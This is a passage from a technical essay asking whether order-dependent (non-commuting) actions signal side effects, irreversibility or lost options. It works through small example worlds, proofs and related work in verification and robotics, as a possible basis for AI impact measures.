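# Whether order-dependent actions signal side effects and irreversibility

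## What does it mean for actions to commute, and why might it matter?

Two actions commute when doing them in either order gives the same result. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions* (Serval, 2026) gives an example of actions that commute and an example of actions that don't. Moving an object left and then up puts it in the same place as moving it up and then left, but turning it about a fixed point and then sliding it puts it in a different place than sliding it and then turning it.

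AI safety researchers also worry that an agent pursuing a task will change parts of the world that nobody asked it to change, and that some of those changes will be permanent. To discourage this, they have designed impact measures, which score how much an agent disturbs the world. Designers usually subtract this score from the agent's reward. Order dependence might be a warning sign that is easier to check. If swapping two actions changes the outcome, perhaps one of them does something the task didn't call for, or something that can't be undone.

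### A letter, a copier and a match

A state is a model's full description of the world at one moment. An action is a rule that takes each state to a next state. These definitions are close to the standard ones in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, uses a version in which an action may also lead to any of several next states with different probabilities.

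One example is a letter that someone can copy or burn. The model has four states, defined by whether the original exists and whether at least one copy exists. The three actions are copy, burn (the original) and discard (all copies). An action with nothing to work on leaves the state unchanged, as does copying when a copy already exists, because the state does not include the number of copies.

| State before | after copy | after burn | after discard |
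|---|---|---|---|
| original only | original and copy | nothing | original only |
| original and copy | original and copy | copy only | original only |
| copy only | copy only | copy only | nothing |
| nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

If only the original exists, copying and then burning leaves a copy, while burning and then copying leaves nothing. The two actions therefore do not commute at that state, which is called order-dependence. At each of the other three states, both orders lead to the same result, so order-dependence is a property of a pair of actions at a particular state and may be absent at a state one step away. Burn and discard commute at every state because both orders always leave nothing.

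An order test compares the results of doing the same actions in different orders from the same starting state. When chance is involved, it compares the probabilities of the end states, and one run of each order may not be enough. *Commutative Stochastic Games* (2016), a game theory paper unrelated to safety, contains a small example with two actions, T and B, and two absorbing states (states that no action can change), one with a payoff of 1 and the other with a payoff of 0. From the starting state, B then T always ends in the state with a payoff of 0, while T then B ends there only half the time. Someone who ran each order once would therefore see no difference half the time.

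What to do about an action with nothing to work on is a modelling choice, and not an innocent one. Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, study a close cousin of the letter: an agent moves left or right around a ring and can eat an item when it stands on it. Stepping onto the item and then eating removes the item; trying to eat first and then stepping leaves it there. If eating elsewhere counts as doing nothing, the agent's action sequences fall into 64 classes with distinct effects. If the model forbids eating elsewhere, there are 20. On that stricter convention, burning the only letter disables copying, which was possible before the burning and is not possible after it. The order test then has one completed run and one that broke off, and whoever runs it has to decide whether to count that as a difference. (It seems natural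 to do so.)

The reachable set contains the agent's current state and every state it can still get to from there. It formally represents the agent's options. An agent with only the original can reach all four states. Making a copy keeps all four reachable, because the agent can discard the copy and return to having only the original. Burning the original without a copy leaves one reachable state, while burning it after copying leaves two.

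An action is reversible at a state if some later sequence of actions leads back to that state. Copying is reversible at every state, because discarding undoes it at the one state where it adds a copy, and at the other three states copying changes nothing. But no single sequence reverses copying from every state. If there is an original, copying leads to the same state whether or not there was already a copy, and one sequence cannot lead from there back to both starting states. Dean and colleagues found the same in a two-by-two grid with a single wall, where an agent can undo every move, but for some moves the sequence that does so depends on where the agent started.

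### Side effects, irreversibility and lost options

On the podcast AXRP (2021), DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna gave the stock example of a side effect. A robot has to cross a room and will break a vase in the middle if it takes the direct path. A side effect is a change to the world that the agent's task did not require, and breaking the vase is one because the robot could have gone around it.

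That definition does not depend on whether an effect is permanent. A robot that shoves a chair aside when it could have walked past has caused a side effect, even though anyone can put the chair back. Conversely, breaking eggs is irreversible, but Krakovna (2018) points out in *AI Safety* that the broken eggs are not a side effect of making an omelette, because the robot cannot make one without breaking them.

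Whether an action is irreversible depends heavily on what the state includes, and not on the task. In one environment from Leike and colleagues, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or a longer route by pushing it right, where the agent can still push it back. The agent's reward covers only reaching the goal quickly, while a hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Krakovna notes that once the box has moved at all, the agent and the box cannot both return to their starting positions. Both routes are therefore irreversible if the state is the whole grid, but only the short route is irreversible if the state is just the position of the box.

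When only the agent acts and each action has only one possible result, an action is irreversible at a state exactly when it loses options, meaning that it shrinks the set of states the agent can reach. Suppose an action takes the world from state s to a new state. If the agent can get back to s, it can still reach everything it could reach before. If it can't, the reachable set has lost at least s.

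The two notions still differ when we consider how much is lost and whether anyone wanted it. Burning the only letter makes three of the four states unreachable. Burning it after copying it makes two unreachable, and someone who only wants to read the text loses nothing because the copy remains. An agent can also lose an option temporarily while every reachable state stays reachable. For example, locking a door stops people from walking through it until someone unlocks it.

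*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of AI agents, builds irreversibility into its definition of a side effect. It calls an action "side-effect-bearing" if the action alters designated outside systems, compared with doing nothing, and the agent alone cannot reverse the change immediately and at no cost. This definition includes a payment that the user asked for but excludes a needless database entry that the agent can delete immediately at no cost. It may suit an underwriter, but it would be a poor choice for asking what order-dependence signals, because any evidence of irreversibility would already be partial evidence of a side effect.

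### Three claims about order

The proposal is that order-dependence signals side effects, irreversibility, and lost options. Each of these three claims has an intuition behind it.

The vase example can illustrate side effects if we add a second action, in which the owner puts the vase on a shelf. If the robot takes the direct path, the vase breaks when the robot crosses first but stays safe when the owner shelves it first. If the robot goes around, both orders end with the robot across the room and the vase on the shelf. Order therefore matters only for the route that can break the vase. When two actions change separate things, and neither depends on what the other changes, their order cannot matter, so order-dependence is always evidence that the actions interact in some way. Inferring a side effect from that interaction is doubtful, because filling a kettle and switching it on also interact,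 and making tea requires them to.

Order-dependence might signal irreversibility because an irreversible action sets a deadline for other actions. The only copy of a letter must be copied before it is burned, so the order of copying and burning changes the result. A reversible change seems to set no such deadline, since one can restore the old state and carry on. But in an order test, the two actions run back to back with no chance to restore anything in between, so reversible changes can also turn out to be order-dependent.

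An action that removes an option fails to commute with it almost by definition. If one action disables another, the disabled action can have its effect only if it is taken first.

An order test is appealing in practice because it needs only two short runs and no knowledge of anyone's values. The usual impact measures need more. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, lists three ingredients: a baseline, which is a default world to compare with the actual one, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what actions do. It also explains why a measure that ignores human concerns goes wrong. An AI might calculate that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing all humans would be trivial by comparison, so someone has to specify which changes count. Relative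 reachability, the best-known measure based on reachable sets, also requires considering far more states than is feasible in a realistic environment.

Other safety checks depend on labels. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool an agent can use has a declared type, such as "destructive" for changes that nobody can undo. A program checks the agent's recorded calls against these declarations. On one set of test tasks, it found 94 cases where the agent deleted something or sent a message without the user's confirmation. This works well if the declarations are right, but somebody has to write them, whereas a test of whether the order of actions matters would not need them.

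Testing whether actions commute still requires a small value judgement. Someone has to decide which details are too trivial to count when comparing end states, because hardly any two actions commute if the state is described finely enough (including exactly where the ash fell, say). This is a far smaller judgement than listing everything people care about.

Order also causes problems for current AI agents. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, showed that tool calls in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can take effect in a different order from the one intended. Khan also describes a hypothetical case in which an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June, but the agent still books the 14th. If the user had changed the date before the agent read it,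 the booking would have been correct. Reordering does no harm when actions commute, but when they don't and one of them is a payment or an email, the mistake may be impossible to repair.

### Getting back to the start

The second run has to start from the same state as the first, which can be hard to arrange. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2020) ran order tests on simulated robots in *Sensory Commutativity of Action Sequences for Embodied Agents*. They acknowledge that in real life, breaking a glass makes a second run impossible. So the test is hardest to run on the actions it would be most useful to detect. Software agents have the same problem. According to *Atomix* (2026), rolling an agent back to a checkpoint restores its memory but does not undo an email or booking it has already sent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of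 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggest using a learned world model to simulate one of the two runs. Serval's results indicate how well this currently works. Serval took two pretrained models for Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher shoves a T-shaped block, and built 300 scenes with two moves each, one aimed roughly at the block and one turned well away from it. In 209 scenes, the block's final position differed by at least 2 pixels between the two orders, typically by about 25. Serval then scored how well the models predicted the difference between the two outcomes, as represented inside the models. An exact prediction would score 1, and predicting no difference would score 0. The models scored 0.47 and 0.50, rising to 0.64 and 0.72 when Serval gave them the true image after the first move. Simulating a run in such a model would get the size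 or nature of many order effects wrong.

Nothing harmful happened in any of the 209 scenes, yet an alarm triggered by order-dependence would have gone off in more than two thirds of them. That fraction is not a base rate for everyday life, since one move always pointed at the block.

### Where the idea stands

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an impact measure based on commutation. Seven searches of a preprint archive and three of the web and discussion forums, all worded differently, found none. The measures that Naiff and Goel review compare features of the world, the agent's ability to achieve various goals, or the states it can reach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the same families three years later and extends one of them, so work on impact measures continues, but without using commutation. The closest earlier work is Henri Poincaré's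 1895 writing on space and geometry and David Philipona's 2008 writing on how action sequences combine. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues drew on this work to study how a robot might learn to perceive its surroundings, not whether it is safe.

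## Does order-dependence imply irreversibility, or the reverse?

Neither implies the other. Two actions can be order-dependent even if the agent can undo both, and they can commute even if both are permanent. Four small worlds give an example of each combination.

| | Every action is reversible | Some action is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| The actions commute | steps around a ring | breaking two vases |
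| The actions are order-dependent | swapping three cards | copying and burning a letter |

### Ring, cards and vases

A token sits on a ring of twelve squares, and an agent can move it one square clockwise or anticlockwise. Making both moves, in either order, returns the token to its starting square, so the moves commute at every state. Each move also undoes the other from every square, so each has a fixed undo.

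Actions can be order-dependent and still reversible. Suppose three cards lie in a row, in the order ABC, and an agent can swap the cards in positions 1 and 2 or the cards in positions 2 and 3. Swapping 1-2 and then 2-3 turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Swapping 2-3 and then 1-2 gives ACB and then CAB. The two swaps are therefore order-dependent at ABC, and also at the other five arrangements, because the letters are only labels. Yet repeating a swap immediately undoes it. An agent that used the wrong order can also correct the result without backtracking, because doing the 1-2 swap and then the 2-3 swap again turns BCA into CAB.

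The third example world has two vases, each whole or broken, and two actions, "break vase 1" and "break vase 2". Breaking a broken vase changes nothing. Both orders end with two broken vases from any starting state, so the actions commute everywhere and no test of their order shows a difference. Yet neither action can be undone. If both vases start whole, breaking them one at a time shrinks the set of reachable states from four to two and then to one.

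The letter fills the last box: burning the only original is permanent, and it does not commute with copying.

Someone who used order-dependence to detect irreversibility would get a false positive at every arrangement of the cards and miss the breaking of both vases. The missed breakages are more worrying, and they aren't specific to vases. Two actions commute whenever each puts a separate thing into a fixed final condition, as when someone deletes two unrelated files or fells two trees. Any action also commutes with itself and with doing nothing. A tester can therefore detect an irreversible action only by pairing it with another action that interacts with it.

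### Sets that only grow

Engineers deliberately build systems whose actions commute but cannot be undone. Many online services keep copies of the same data on several machines, and updates can reach those machines in different orders. In *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types*, Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011) describe ways of storing data so that the copies still end up identical. One of the simplest is the grow-only set, which lets users add elements and look them up but not remove them. The order of additions doesn't affect the set's final contents, and no addition can be undone. The set has the same structure as the two-vase world, with one vase for every possible element.

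The designers left out removal because adding and removing the same element do not commute, so allowing additions to be undone would make order matter. Shapiro and colleagues give an example in which three machines start with empty sets. The first adds an element and then removes it, while the second adds the same element. The first machine receives the second's addition last, so its set ends up containing the element. The third machine receives both additions and then the removal, so its set ends up empty. The first and third machines have received all the updates, but their sets differ.

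Their two-phase set allows removal, but a removed element can never come back. The software keeps one grow-only set of everything anyone has added and another of everything anyone has removed, and it treats an element as present if it is in the first and not in the second. Removing an element therefore means permanently adding it to the second set. Both designs achieve order-independence by giving up reversibility, which is roughly the opposite of what the proposal would lead one to expect.

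Commuting actions can also be reversible. If users can raise or lower a shared counter by one, the two actions commute and each undoes the other, as on the ring. They become order-dependent if the software ignores attempts to lower the counter below zero. Starting from zero, up then down ends at zero, but down then up ends at one. Neither result is permanent, since users can still take the counter from any value to any other.

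Shapiro and colleagues also define two operations as commuting only if each remains possible after the other and both orders give equivalent results. Under that definition, two actions do not commute if performing one makes the other impossible.

### When commuting guarantees an undo

Order-dependence and reversibility are linked in one case. If the agent can get from every state to every other, and all actions commute in every state, then each action can be undone by a fixed sequence of actions that works wherever the action was taken.

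The first assumption alone makes every action reversible, because the agent can always return to the state it was in before. If actions also commute, the same sequence undoes a given action from every state, so the agent can undo the action without knowing the earlier state.

The proof takes a few lines. Pick any action a and any state s, and write a(s) for the state that a leads to from s. The agent can get from a(s) back to s, so let t be a sequence of actions that does this. The claim is that t undoes a from every other state s′ as well. Let u be a sequence that leads from s to s′. Then

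t(a(s′)) = t(a(u(s))) = u(t(a(s))) = u(s) = s′.

The first step replaces s′ with the result of doing u from s. The second moves u from the start of the sequence to the end, which is allowed because all the actions commute. The third uses the fact that t returns a(s) to s, and the last uses the fact that u leads from s to s′.

On the ring of twelve, t could be one anticlockwise step or eleven more clockwise steps, and either works from every square. With the vases, the actions commute but can't be undone, so no t exists. This is why the proof must assume that the agent can reach every state from every other. With the cards, every arrangement is reachable from every other and each swap has a fixed undo, but the swaps don't commute, so the converse of the theorem is false.

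The contrapositive of the theorem is that if the agent can get from every state to every other and some action has no fixed undo, then the order of some two actions must matter. If there are finitely many states, the action without a fixed undo must itself fail to commute with some other action.

To see why, suppose that a commutes with every action, and consider the set of states that a can lead to. If the agent is in one of them, say a(r), and takes an action x, it arrives at x(a(r)), which equals a(x(r)) and so is also in the set. The agent can therefore never leave the set, and since it can reach every state, the set must contain every state. Because there are finitely many states, a cannot send two of them to the same place, so it permutes them. Repeating a enough times then returns every state to itself, so the repetitions after the first are a fixed sequence that undoes a from any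 state.

This version of the guarantee applies only in worlds where the agent can get from any state to any other, so there is no irreversibility for an alarm to detect. In a finite world, an action lacks a fixed undo exactly when it sends two different states to the same one. For example, lowering a counter that stops at zero takes both zero and one to zero. This loses information about the earlier state, but in these worlds the agent can still reach every state.

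### Four worlds from Dean and colleagues

Dean and colleagues counted the classes of action sequences in four small worlds, including the ring with an item to eat and the grid with a wall. Two sequences belong to the same class if they give the same result from every state. It follows from the proof above that if all actions commute and the agent can reach every state, two sequences that give the same result from one state do so from every state, so there are exactly as many classes as states.

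| World | States | Classes | Do all actions commute? | Is every action reversible? | Does every action have a fixed undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two ring grid | 4 | 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| The same grid with a wall | 4 | 26 | no | yes | no |
| Ring with a movable block | 12 | 17 | no | yes | no |
| Ring with an item to eat | 8 | 64 | no | no | no |

The counts in the last three rows treat a blocked action as doing nothing.

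In the ring grid, an agent that walks off one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. With only two squares in each direction, left and right have the same effect, as do up and down. The four classes are staying put, changing column, changing row, and changing both. They all commute, and repeating any of them undoes it.

The wall stands between the two squares of one row. The row wraps around, so moving left from the left-hand square takes the agent to the right-hand one. From the right-hand square, the wall blocks a move to the left. If a blocked move does nothing, "left" ends at the right-hand square from either starting square. To undo it, the agent must move right if it started in the left-hand square and stay put if it started in the right-hand one. "Left" is therefore reversible, but no single action always undoes it. Dean and colleagues stress this distinction because earlier work on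 how agents might represent symmetries used algebraic groups, which require each action to have one inverse that works from all states.

The paper lists the wall world as commutative, but its own table of moves contradicts this. From the left-hand square, left then right returns the agent to that square, while right then left leaves it on the right-hand square because the wall blocks the first move. The theorem also rules out the listing, since the agent can reach every state and no fixed sequence of moves undoes "left" from every state. The corollary rules it out too, since there are 26 classes for four states. The listing looks like a mistake, but it doesn't affect the paper's main point about this world, which depends on the missing inverses.

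One wall turns four classes into 26 because a sideways move affects the two rows differently. It swaps the columns for agents that are in the open row at that moment and sends both columns to one side for agents in the walled row. For each starting row, a sequence of moves therefore keeps the columns, swaps them, sends both to the left or sends both to the right. Only 13 combinations of these effects are possible across the two starting rows. One has no sideways effect, eight merge the columns for one starting row only, and four merge them for both. Each combination can occur with the rows left in place or exchanged, which gives 26 classes.

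If blocked moves are instead forbidden, there are 59 classes, because sequences can also differ in where an agent can complete them. For example, "left" and "left, left, left" have the same effect from all four squares when blocked moves do nothing. When blocked moves are forbidden, an agent at the left-hand square of the walled row can complete the first sequence but not the second, so they fall into different classes.

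The stricter rule has the opposite effect on the world with an item to eat, as the drop from 64 classes to 20 showed. On a ring of four squares, the lenient rule distinguishes sequences by how far the agent ends up from where it began (four possibilities) and by which starting squares lead to it eating the item (sixteen possibilities). Under the strict rule, an agent can complete a sequence that includes eating from one starting square at most. That leaves four classes of pure movement and sixteen with one meal. (The 59 for the wall includes a class for sequences that no agent can complete from anywhere, and the 20 leaves that class out, so the two totals are not quite on the same footing.)

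The choice of rule can change the result of an order test as well as the algebra. Suppose an agent can break a vase by dropping it or by hitting it with a hammer, and the state records only whether the vase is whole. If acting on a broken vase does nothing, the two actions commute. If the model forbids acting on a broken vase, each action disables the other, and they do not commute under Shapiro and colleagues' definition.

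The movable block example is more favourable to order-dependence as a signal of side effects. An agent walks around a ring of four squares, one of which holds a block, and walking into the block pushes it along. Suppose the agent is just to the right of the block. Moving right then left changes nothing. Moving left then right also returns the agent to its starting square, but leaves the block one square further left. If the agent's task did not involve the block, the order test has detected a side effect, but not a permanent one. If the agent instead keeps going left after the push, three more steps return both the agent and the block to where they started. This is possible because the ring has no corners, unlike the gridworld where walls could leave a box stuck in one.

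Eating the item is the only irreversible action in the four worlds. Dean and colleagues describe it as a move from one "reversible plane" to another. Both before and after eating, the agent can walk to any of the four squares on the ring and back, and walking steps commute with each other. Order-dependence appears only between walking and eating, and only while the item is still there.

### Worlds with one-way steps

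A version of the theorem still holds in worlds like this one, where the agent cannot get from every state to every other. These are the worlds that matter for irreversibility. Two states belong to the same group if the agent can get from each to the other. *Constrained Synchronization for Commutative Automata and Automata with Simple Idempotents* (Hoffmann, 2021) studies abstract machines whose inputs all commute, and uses the fact that an input always takes all the states in a group into a single group. The earlier proof still works within a group, so in a commuting world each action does one of two things to each group. Either it keeps the agent inside the group from every state in it, and one sequence of actions undoes it throughout the group, or it takes the agent out for good from every state in it.

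Actions whose order doesn't matter can be reversible or irreversible, and a model of piled sand shows both cases. Grains lie on a set of sites, and a site with too many grains topples, passing grains to its neighbours or over the edge. An action drops one grain on a chosen site and waits for the toppling to stop. These actions commute, but they are not all reversible. *The Abelian sandpile; a mathematical introduction* proves that they all have inverses on the recurrent arrangements, those that keep coming back as grains fall at random.

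A pile with two sites illustrates this. Each site can hold at most one grain, and a site with two grains topples, sending one to the other site and one over the edge. Here 10 means a grain on the left site only. Dropping grains on the left takes the pile from 00 to 10, then 01, then 11, then back to 10. Dropping them on the right takes it from 00 to 01, then 10, then 11, then back to 01. After the first grain falls, the sites are never both empty again. Among the other three arrangements, dropping a grain on the left undoes dropping one on the right, and vice versa.

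*Abelian networks III. The critical group* (2014) gives a general form of this. When the actions commute and have only finitely many distinct effects, there is always a set of states on which every action has an inverse, and an agent that does each action often enough ends up in that set. The inverses may not undo the changes that led there. In the two-vase world, the set contains only the state in which both vases are broken and breaking them has no further effect.

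The same work defines a "burning element", an input that returns the system to its starting state exactly when that state is recurrent. In the two-site pile, adding one grain to each site is such an input. If the pile returns to the same arrangement, its one permanent change had already happened; otherwise, the change has just happened. This test detects an irreversible change that no comparison of orders on this pile would show.

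Commuting also rules out a usable reset, which agents often need. Hoffmann studies sequences that bring a machine to one definite state wherever it started, which an operator might want for a planetary rover or a satellite whose condition is unknown. If all actions commute, that state must be absorbing, meaning that no action leaves it. Let w be the reset sequence and q the state it leads to. Taking any action x after the reset has the same result as taking x first and then resetting, which is q. A robot that can return to its dock from anywhere using a fixed routine, and can then drive away, must therefore have some order-dependent actions. An alarm based on order-dependence would sometimes go off in such a robot merely because it has a working reset.

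Another result, about real irreversibility, is more favourable to the proposal. Suppose an action a is reversible at a state s but irreversible at another state s′, and the agent can travel between s and s′ in both directions. For example, a robot swinging its arm has no lasting effect in an empty corner but breaks a vase when next to one, and the robot can walk between the two places. At some point on the walk from the vase to the corner, swinging and then taking the next step must give a different result from taking the step and then swinging.

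The order of swinging and walking must matter at some point on the way from the vase to the corner. If it never did, swinging at the vase and then walking to the corner would have the same result as walking to the corner and then swinging. But the agent can undo a swing in the corner and then walk back to the vase, so it could also undo the swing at the vase, contradicting the assumption that this swing is irreversible.

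When an action's permanence depends on where the agent is, and the agent can come and go freely, order tests along the route are sure to find a difference. Many physical accidents have this form, with a movement that is harmless in one place and destructive in another. The tests don't show which differences come from damage, since a wall on the route could produce one too. The guarantee also doesn't cover actions that are equally permanent from every state the agent can move back and forth between. For example, "break vase 1" works from anywhere in its small world, and a command that deletes a specific file works from any folder.

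## Does order-dependence reveal lost options?

Order-dependence reveals some lost options. If one action makes another impossible, swapping the two usually exposes the loss. But an action can commute with every action and still halve the number of states an agent can reach. Also, in many worlds an agent has most of its options only because order matters.

### When one action rules out another

Suppose action a disables action b, but b does not disable a. For example, burning the only copy of a letter (a) prevents the agent from copying it (b), but the agent can still burn the letter after copying it. If the model forbids blocked actions, the agent can complete "b then a" but not "a then b", so an order test shows a difference whatever else the two actions do.

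People who check software for errors have worked with this case for over thirty years. A model checker is a program that explores every state another program can get into when several of its processes run at once. Taking the same steps in a different order often leads to the same state, so partial-order reduction explores only one of the orders. Godefroid, Holzmann and Pirottin (1995), in *State-Space Caching Revisited*, skip an order only if the steps are "independent". This means that in every reachable state, neither step disables or enables the other, and when both are possible, both orders end in the same state. In one example, the method let them explore 250,000 states without storing more than 500 at once, at about three times the usual running time.

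Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, use the same idea. *About Partial Order Reduction in Planning and Computer Aided Verification* (Wehrle and Helmert, 2012) gives separate names to the ways two actions can fail to be independent. Two actions conflict in a state if the agent can take them in either order but the two orders lead to different states. They interfere if there is some state in which they conflict or one disables the other. Commutative actions must not interfere, and neither may enable the other in any state.

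These definitions give a way to read the result of an order test:

| "a then b" | "b then a" | Relation at the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| completes | completes, same end state | no order-dependence |
| completes | completes, different end state | a and b conflict |
| stops after a | completes | a disables b |
| cannot start | completes | b enables a |
| stops after a | stops after b | each disables the other |

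A tester who records only that one run failed cannot distinguish the third row from the fourth, though they mean opposite things. If the failed run stops at its second step, the first step closed off an option, but if it cannot start at all, the other action would have opened one. For example, unlocking a door and walking through it are order-dependent, even though unlocking the door removes no options.

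Godefroid and Pirottin, in *Refining Dependencies Improves Partial-Order Verification Methods*, describe a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages, where senders add messages at the back and receivers take them from the front. While the buffer is partly full, sending and receiving commute. When it is empty, sending enables receiving, and when it is full, receiving enables sending. Order matters in both states because one action makes the other possible.

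A disabled action may also become available again, as when someone unlocks the locked door. Filling the last space in the buffer disables sending only until someone takes a message out. Finding out whether an action is permanently lost requires checking the reachable set.

Engineers usually detect these relations by looking at which variables each step reads and changes, because running every pair of steps in both orders from every reachable state would be impractical. For example, two steps that only read a shared variable are independent. This method avoids having to return to the starting state for a second run, but it labels some independent steps as order-dependent. Two steps that write to the same variable count as order-dependent even if each only adds one to it, in which case they commute. Godefroid and Pirottin raised the memory saving for one real communication protocol from a factor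 of 5 to a factor of 25 just by recognising more of these exceptions.

Larger steps are also more likely to be order-dependent. *Using Partial-Order Methods in the Formal Validation of Industrial Concurrent Programs* (Godefroid, Peled and Staskauskas, 1996) examines software for telephone exchanges, where a single step may receive one message and send several others. Any two steps that send to the same queue are order-dependent, because swapping them changes the order of the messages, so a step that sends to many queues is less likely to be independent of other steps. Across four examples, partial-order methods reduced the number of steps the checker had to explore by amounts ranging from 13% to more than a factor of five. For the same reason, an order test would presumably detect order-dependence more often in an agent if each of its actions did many things at once.

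### Last seats and single-use actions

All this assumes that unavailable actions cannot be run in the model. If they can be run but do nothing, both orders always complete, and the tester can compare only the end states. This comparison can miss even an irreversible loss. Suppose an agent can write a note on a letter or burn it. Burning disables writing but not the reverse, yet both orders end with the same ashes. Copying and burning gave different results only because the copy survives the fire. In general, if a disables b, then from state s, "a then b" ends at a(s) and "b then a" ends at a(b(s)), so the test detects the loss only if some effect of b survives a.

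Two actions can also disable each other. Say one seat is left on a train, and a clerk can book it for Ana or for Ben. If a blocked booking does nothing, whoever is booked first gets the seat, and the test detects the difference. If blocked bookings aren't allowed in the model, the clerk can't complete both bookings in either order. A tester can still find the lost option by comparing the states in which the two runs stopped, but will miss it if they treat two incomplete runs as a match.

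By contrast, the lenient rule hides the loss in the example of the vase that an agent can either drop or hit with a hammer. Wehrle and Helmert's definition covers both examples, since two actions interfere if one disables the other. It therefore seems best to record disabling separately rather than rely on the end states to show it. The lenient rule does have a precedent, though. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) allows for it in a model of a secure computer, where a command that a user has no permission to give may leave the state unchanged.

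Comparing orders cannot reveal that an action disables only itself. Someone who empties a fire extinguisher cannot empty it again, but swapping the action with itself leaves the sequence the same. The tester has to check directly whether the action is still possible afterwards.

### Waiting as an action

Agents also lose options by doing nothing. If a form is due within the hour, someone who waits an hour can no longer submit it on time. An order test needs two actions to swap, so the model has to include waiting as an action that moves the clock forward. The order then matters, because the form is on time only if the agent submits it before waiting. This is an ordinary case of one-way disabling, since waiting disables submitting but not the reverse.

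In the telephone software, Godefroid and colleagues treat a timer running out as a separate step, as if another processor took it. In one of their examples, a process sends a message, starts a timer and waits for an acknowledgement. If the acknowledgement comes first, the process stops the timer and goes on to the next message. If the timer runs out first, the process reports an error. The order of the two events therefore determines whether the deadline is missed. Their model does not give timers a duration, so a running timer may expire at any moment. The model can show that a deadline exists but not how much time is left.

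Including waiting has a drawback, because waiting fails to commute with anything that starts a process. Switching on a kettle and then waiting five minutes gives hot water, whereas waiting first and then switching it on leaves the water cold. The person who waited first loses only a little time, since they can wait again and have hot water, but the late applicant can't recover this way. Both cases are order-dependent, so telling them apart requires checking what the agent can still do after the worse order.

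If the state includes the date, waiting is also irreversible, since nobody can get back to yesterday. Yet waiting commutes with any action that works the same way every day. Moving a book to another shelf and then waiting until Tuesday has the same result as waiting until Tuesday and then moving the book. Options can therefore disappear without any order-dependence.

### Losses when everything commutes

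Let R(s) be the reachable set from state s, and suppose that a commutes with every action at every state, with blocked actions doing nothing. Any state that the agent can reach after a has the form u(a(s)), where u is some sequence of actions. Because a commutes with each action in u, the agent would have arrived at the same state by doing u first and a last. So

R(a(s)) = a(R(s)).

After taking action a, the agent can reach exactly the states that a leads to from the states it could reach before.

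If the set of reachable states is finite, it shrinks exactly when the action *a* merges states, meaning that *a* leads from two different reachable states to the same one. Merging leaves fewer reachable states. If *a* merges none, the number of reachable states stays the same, and since every state reachable afterwards was also reachable before, the set is unchanged.

Breaking the first of two vases halves the set of reachable states because it merges "both whole" with "only the first broken", and "only the second broken" with "both broken". The loss can be arbitrarily large. With twenty vases, the first breakage cuts the number of reachable states from 1,048,576 to 524,288, yet an order test still gives zero.

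The equation still holds for infinite sets, but the rule about merging does not. For example, waiting a day never merges two dates, but the agent can't return to today afterward.

When a does not commute with everything, the two sides of the equation can differ, and their difference is the amount that order-dependence adds to the loss or subtracts from it. With only the original letter, the agent can reach all four states of the letter world. Burning leads from those four states to only two, "copy only" and "nothing". If burning commuted with the other actions, the agent could still reach both of these after burning the original. But it can reach only "nothing", because it can no longer copy the letter. The agent therefore loses three states, two because burning merges states and one because it burned the letter before copying it. An order test can detect only the loss from burning before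 copying.

Order-dependence can also accompany an option that the user keeps, unlike in the letter world, where the agent loses one. Suppose a counter runs from zero to three, and attempts to go past either end do nothing. Lowering it takes both zero and one to zero, so the four possible values become only zero, one and two. If the actions commuted, three would now be out of reach. But users can get back to three by raising the counter, so they lose nothing. This is possible because raising and lowering don't commute at the ends.

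### Options that exist because order matters

Suppose an agent has k actions, all of which commute, and takes n steps. Its final state depends only on how many times it took each action, so it can end up in at most C(n+k−1, k−1) states, the number of ways to divide n steps among k actions. If order matters, it can end up in as many as kⁿ states, one for each sequence of actions.

| Actions | Steps | Most end states if all actions commute | Most end states if order matters |
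|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 66 | 59,049 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,001 | 9,765,625 |

Ten presses on a two-key keyboard can produce 1,024 different texts, but if each key only advances its own tally counter, they can produce only 11 results, because the counters don't record the order of the presses. If key presses on an ordinary keyboard commuted, typing "dog" and typing "god" would produce the same result.

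These are upper limits, and many order-dependent worlds are small (the letter world has only four states). But the row of cards from the previous section shows the effect even though every action there is reversible. Together, the two swaps reach all six arrangements of three cards. If the swaps commuted, and repeating one still undid it, there would be at most four outcomes: no swap, either one alone, or both. With ten cards, the nine swaps of neighbours reach 3,628,800 arrangements, compared with at most 512 if they commuted.

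Some wheeled robots rely on order-dependence to move in directions their wheels cannot roll. For example, suppose a robot with two wheels can drive forwards or backwards and turn on the spot, but cannot slide sideways. It faces east, drives 1 m, turns 30° left, reverses 1 m and turns 30° right. It is now facing east again, but is 0.5 m south and about 0.13 m east of where it began.

If driving and turning commuted, a robot that drove forward, turned, reversed and turned back would end where it started, because the later movements would cancel the earlier ones. LaValle (2020), in *Lie brackets*, calls this kind of sequence a commutator motion and treats it as a check, in a single run, on whether the movements commute. Parallel parking works similarly because a car, like the robot, cannot move directly sideways.

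LaValle also works out what happens when the movements are very small. Let q be the robot's position and heading, and let f and g be the rates at which driving and turning change q. If each of the four movements lasts a short time Δt, the changes proportional to Δt cancel, and what remains is approximately (Δt)² times

[f, g] = (∂g/∂q) f − (∂f/∂q) g,

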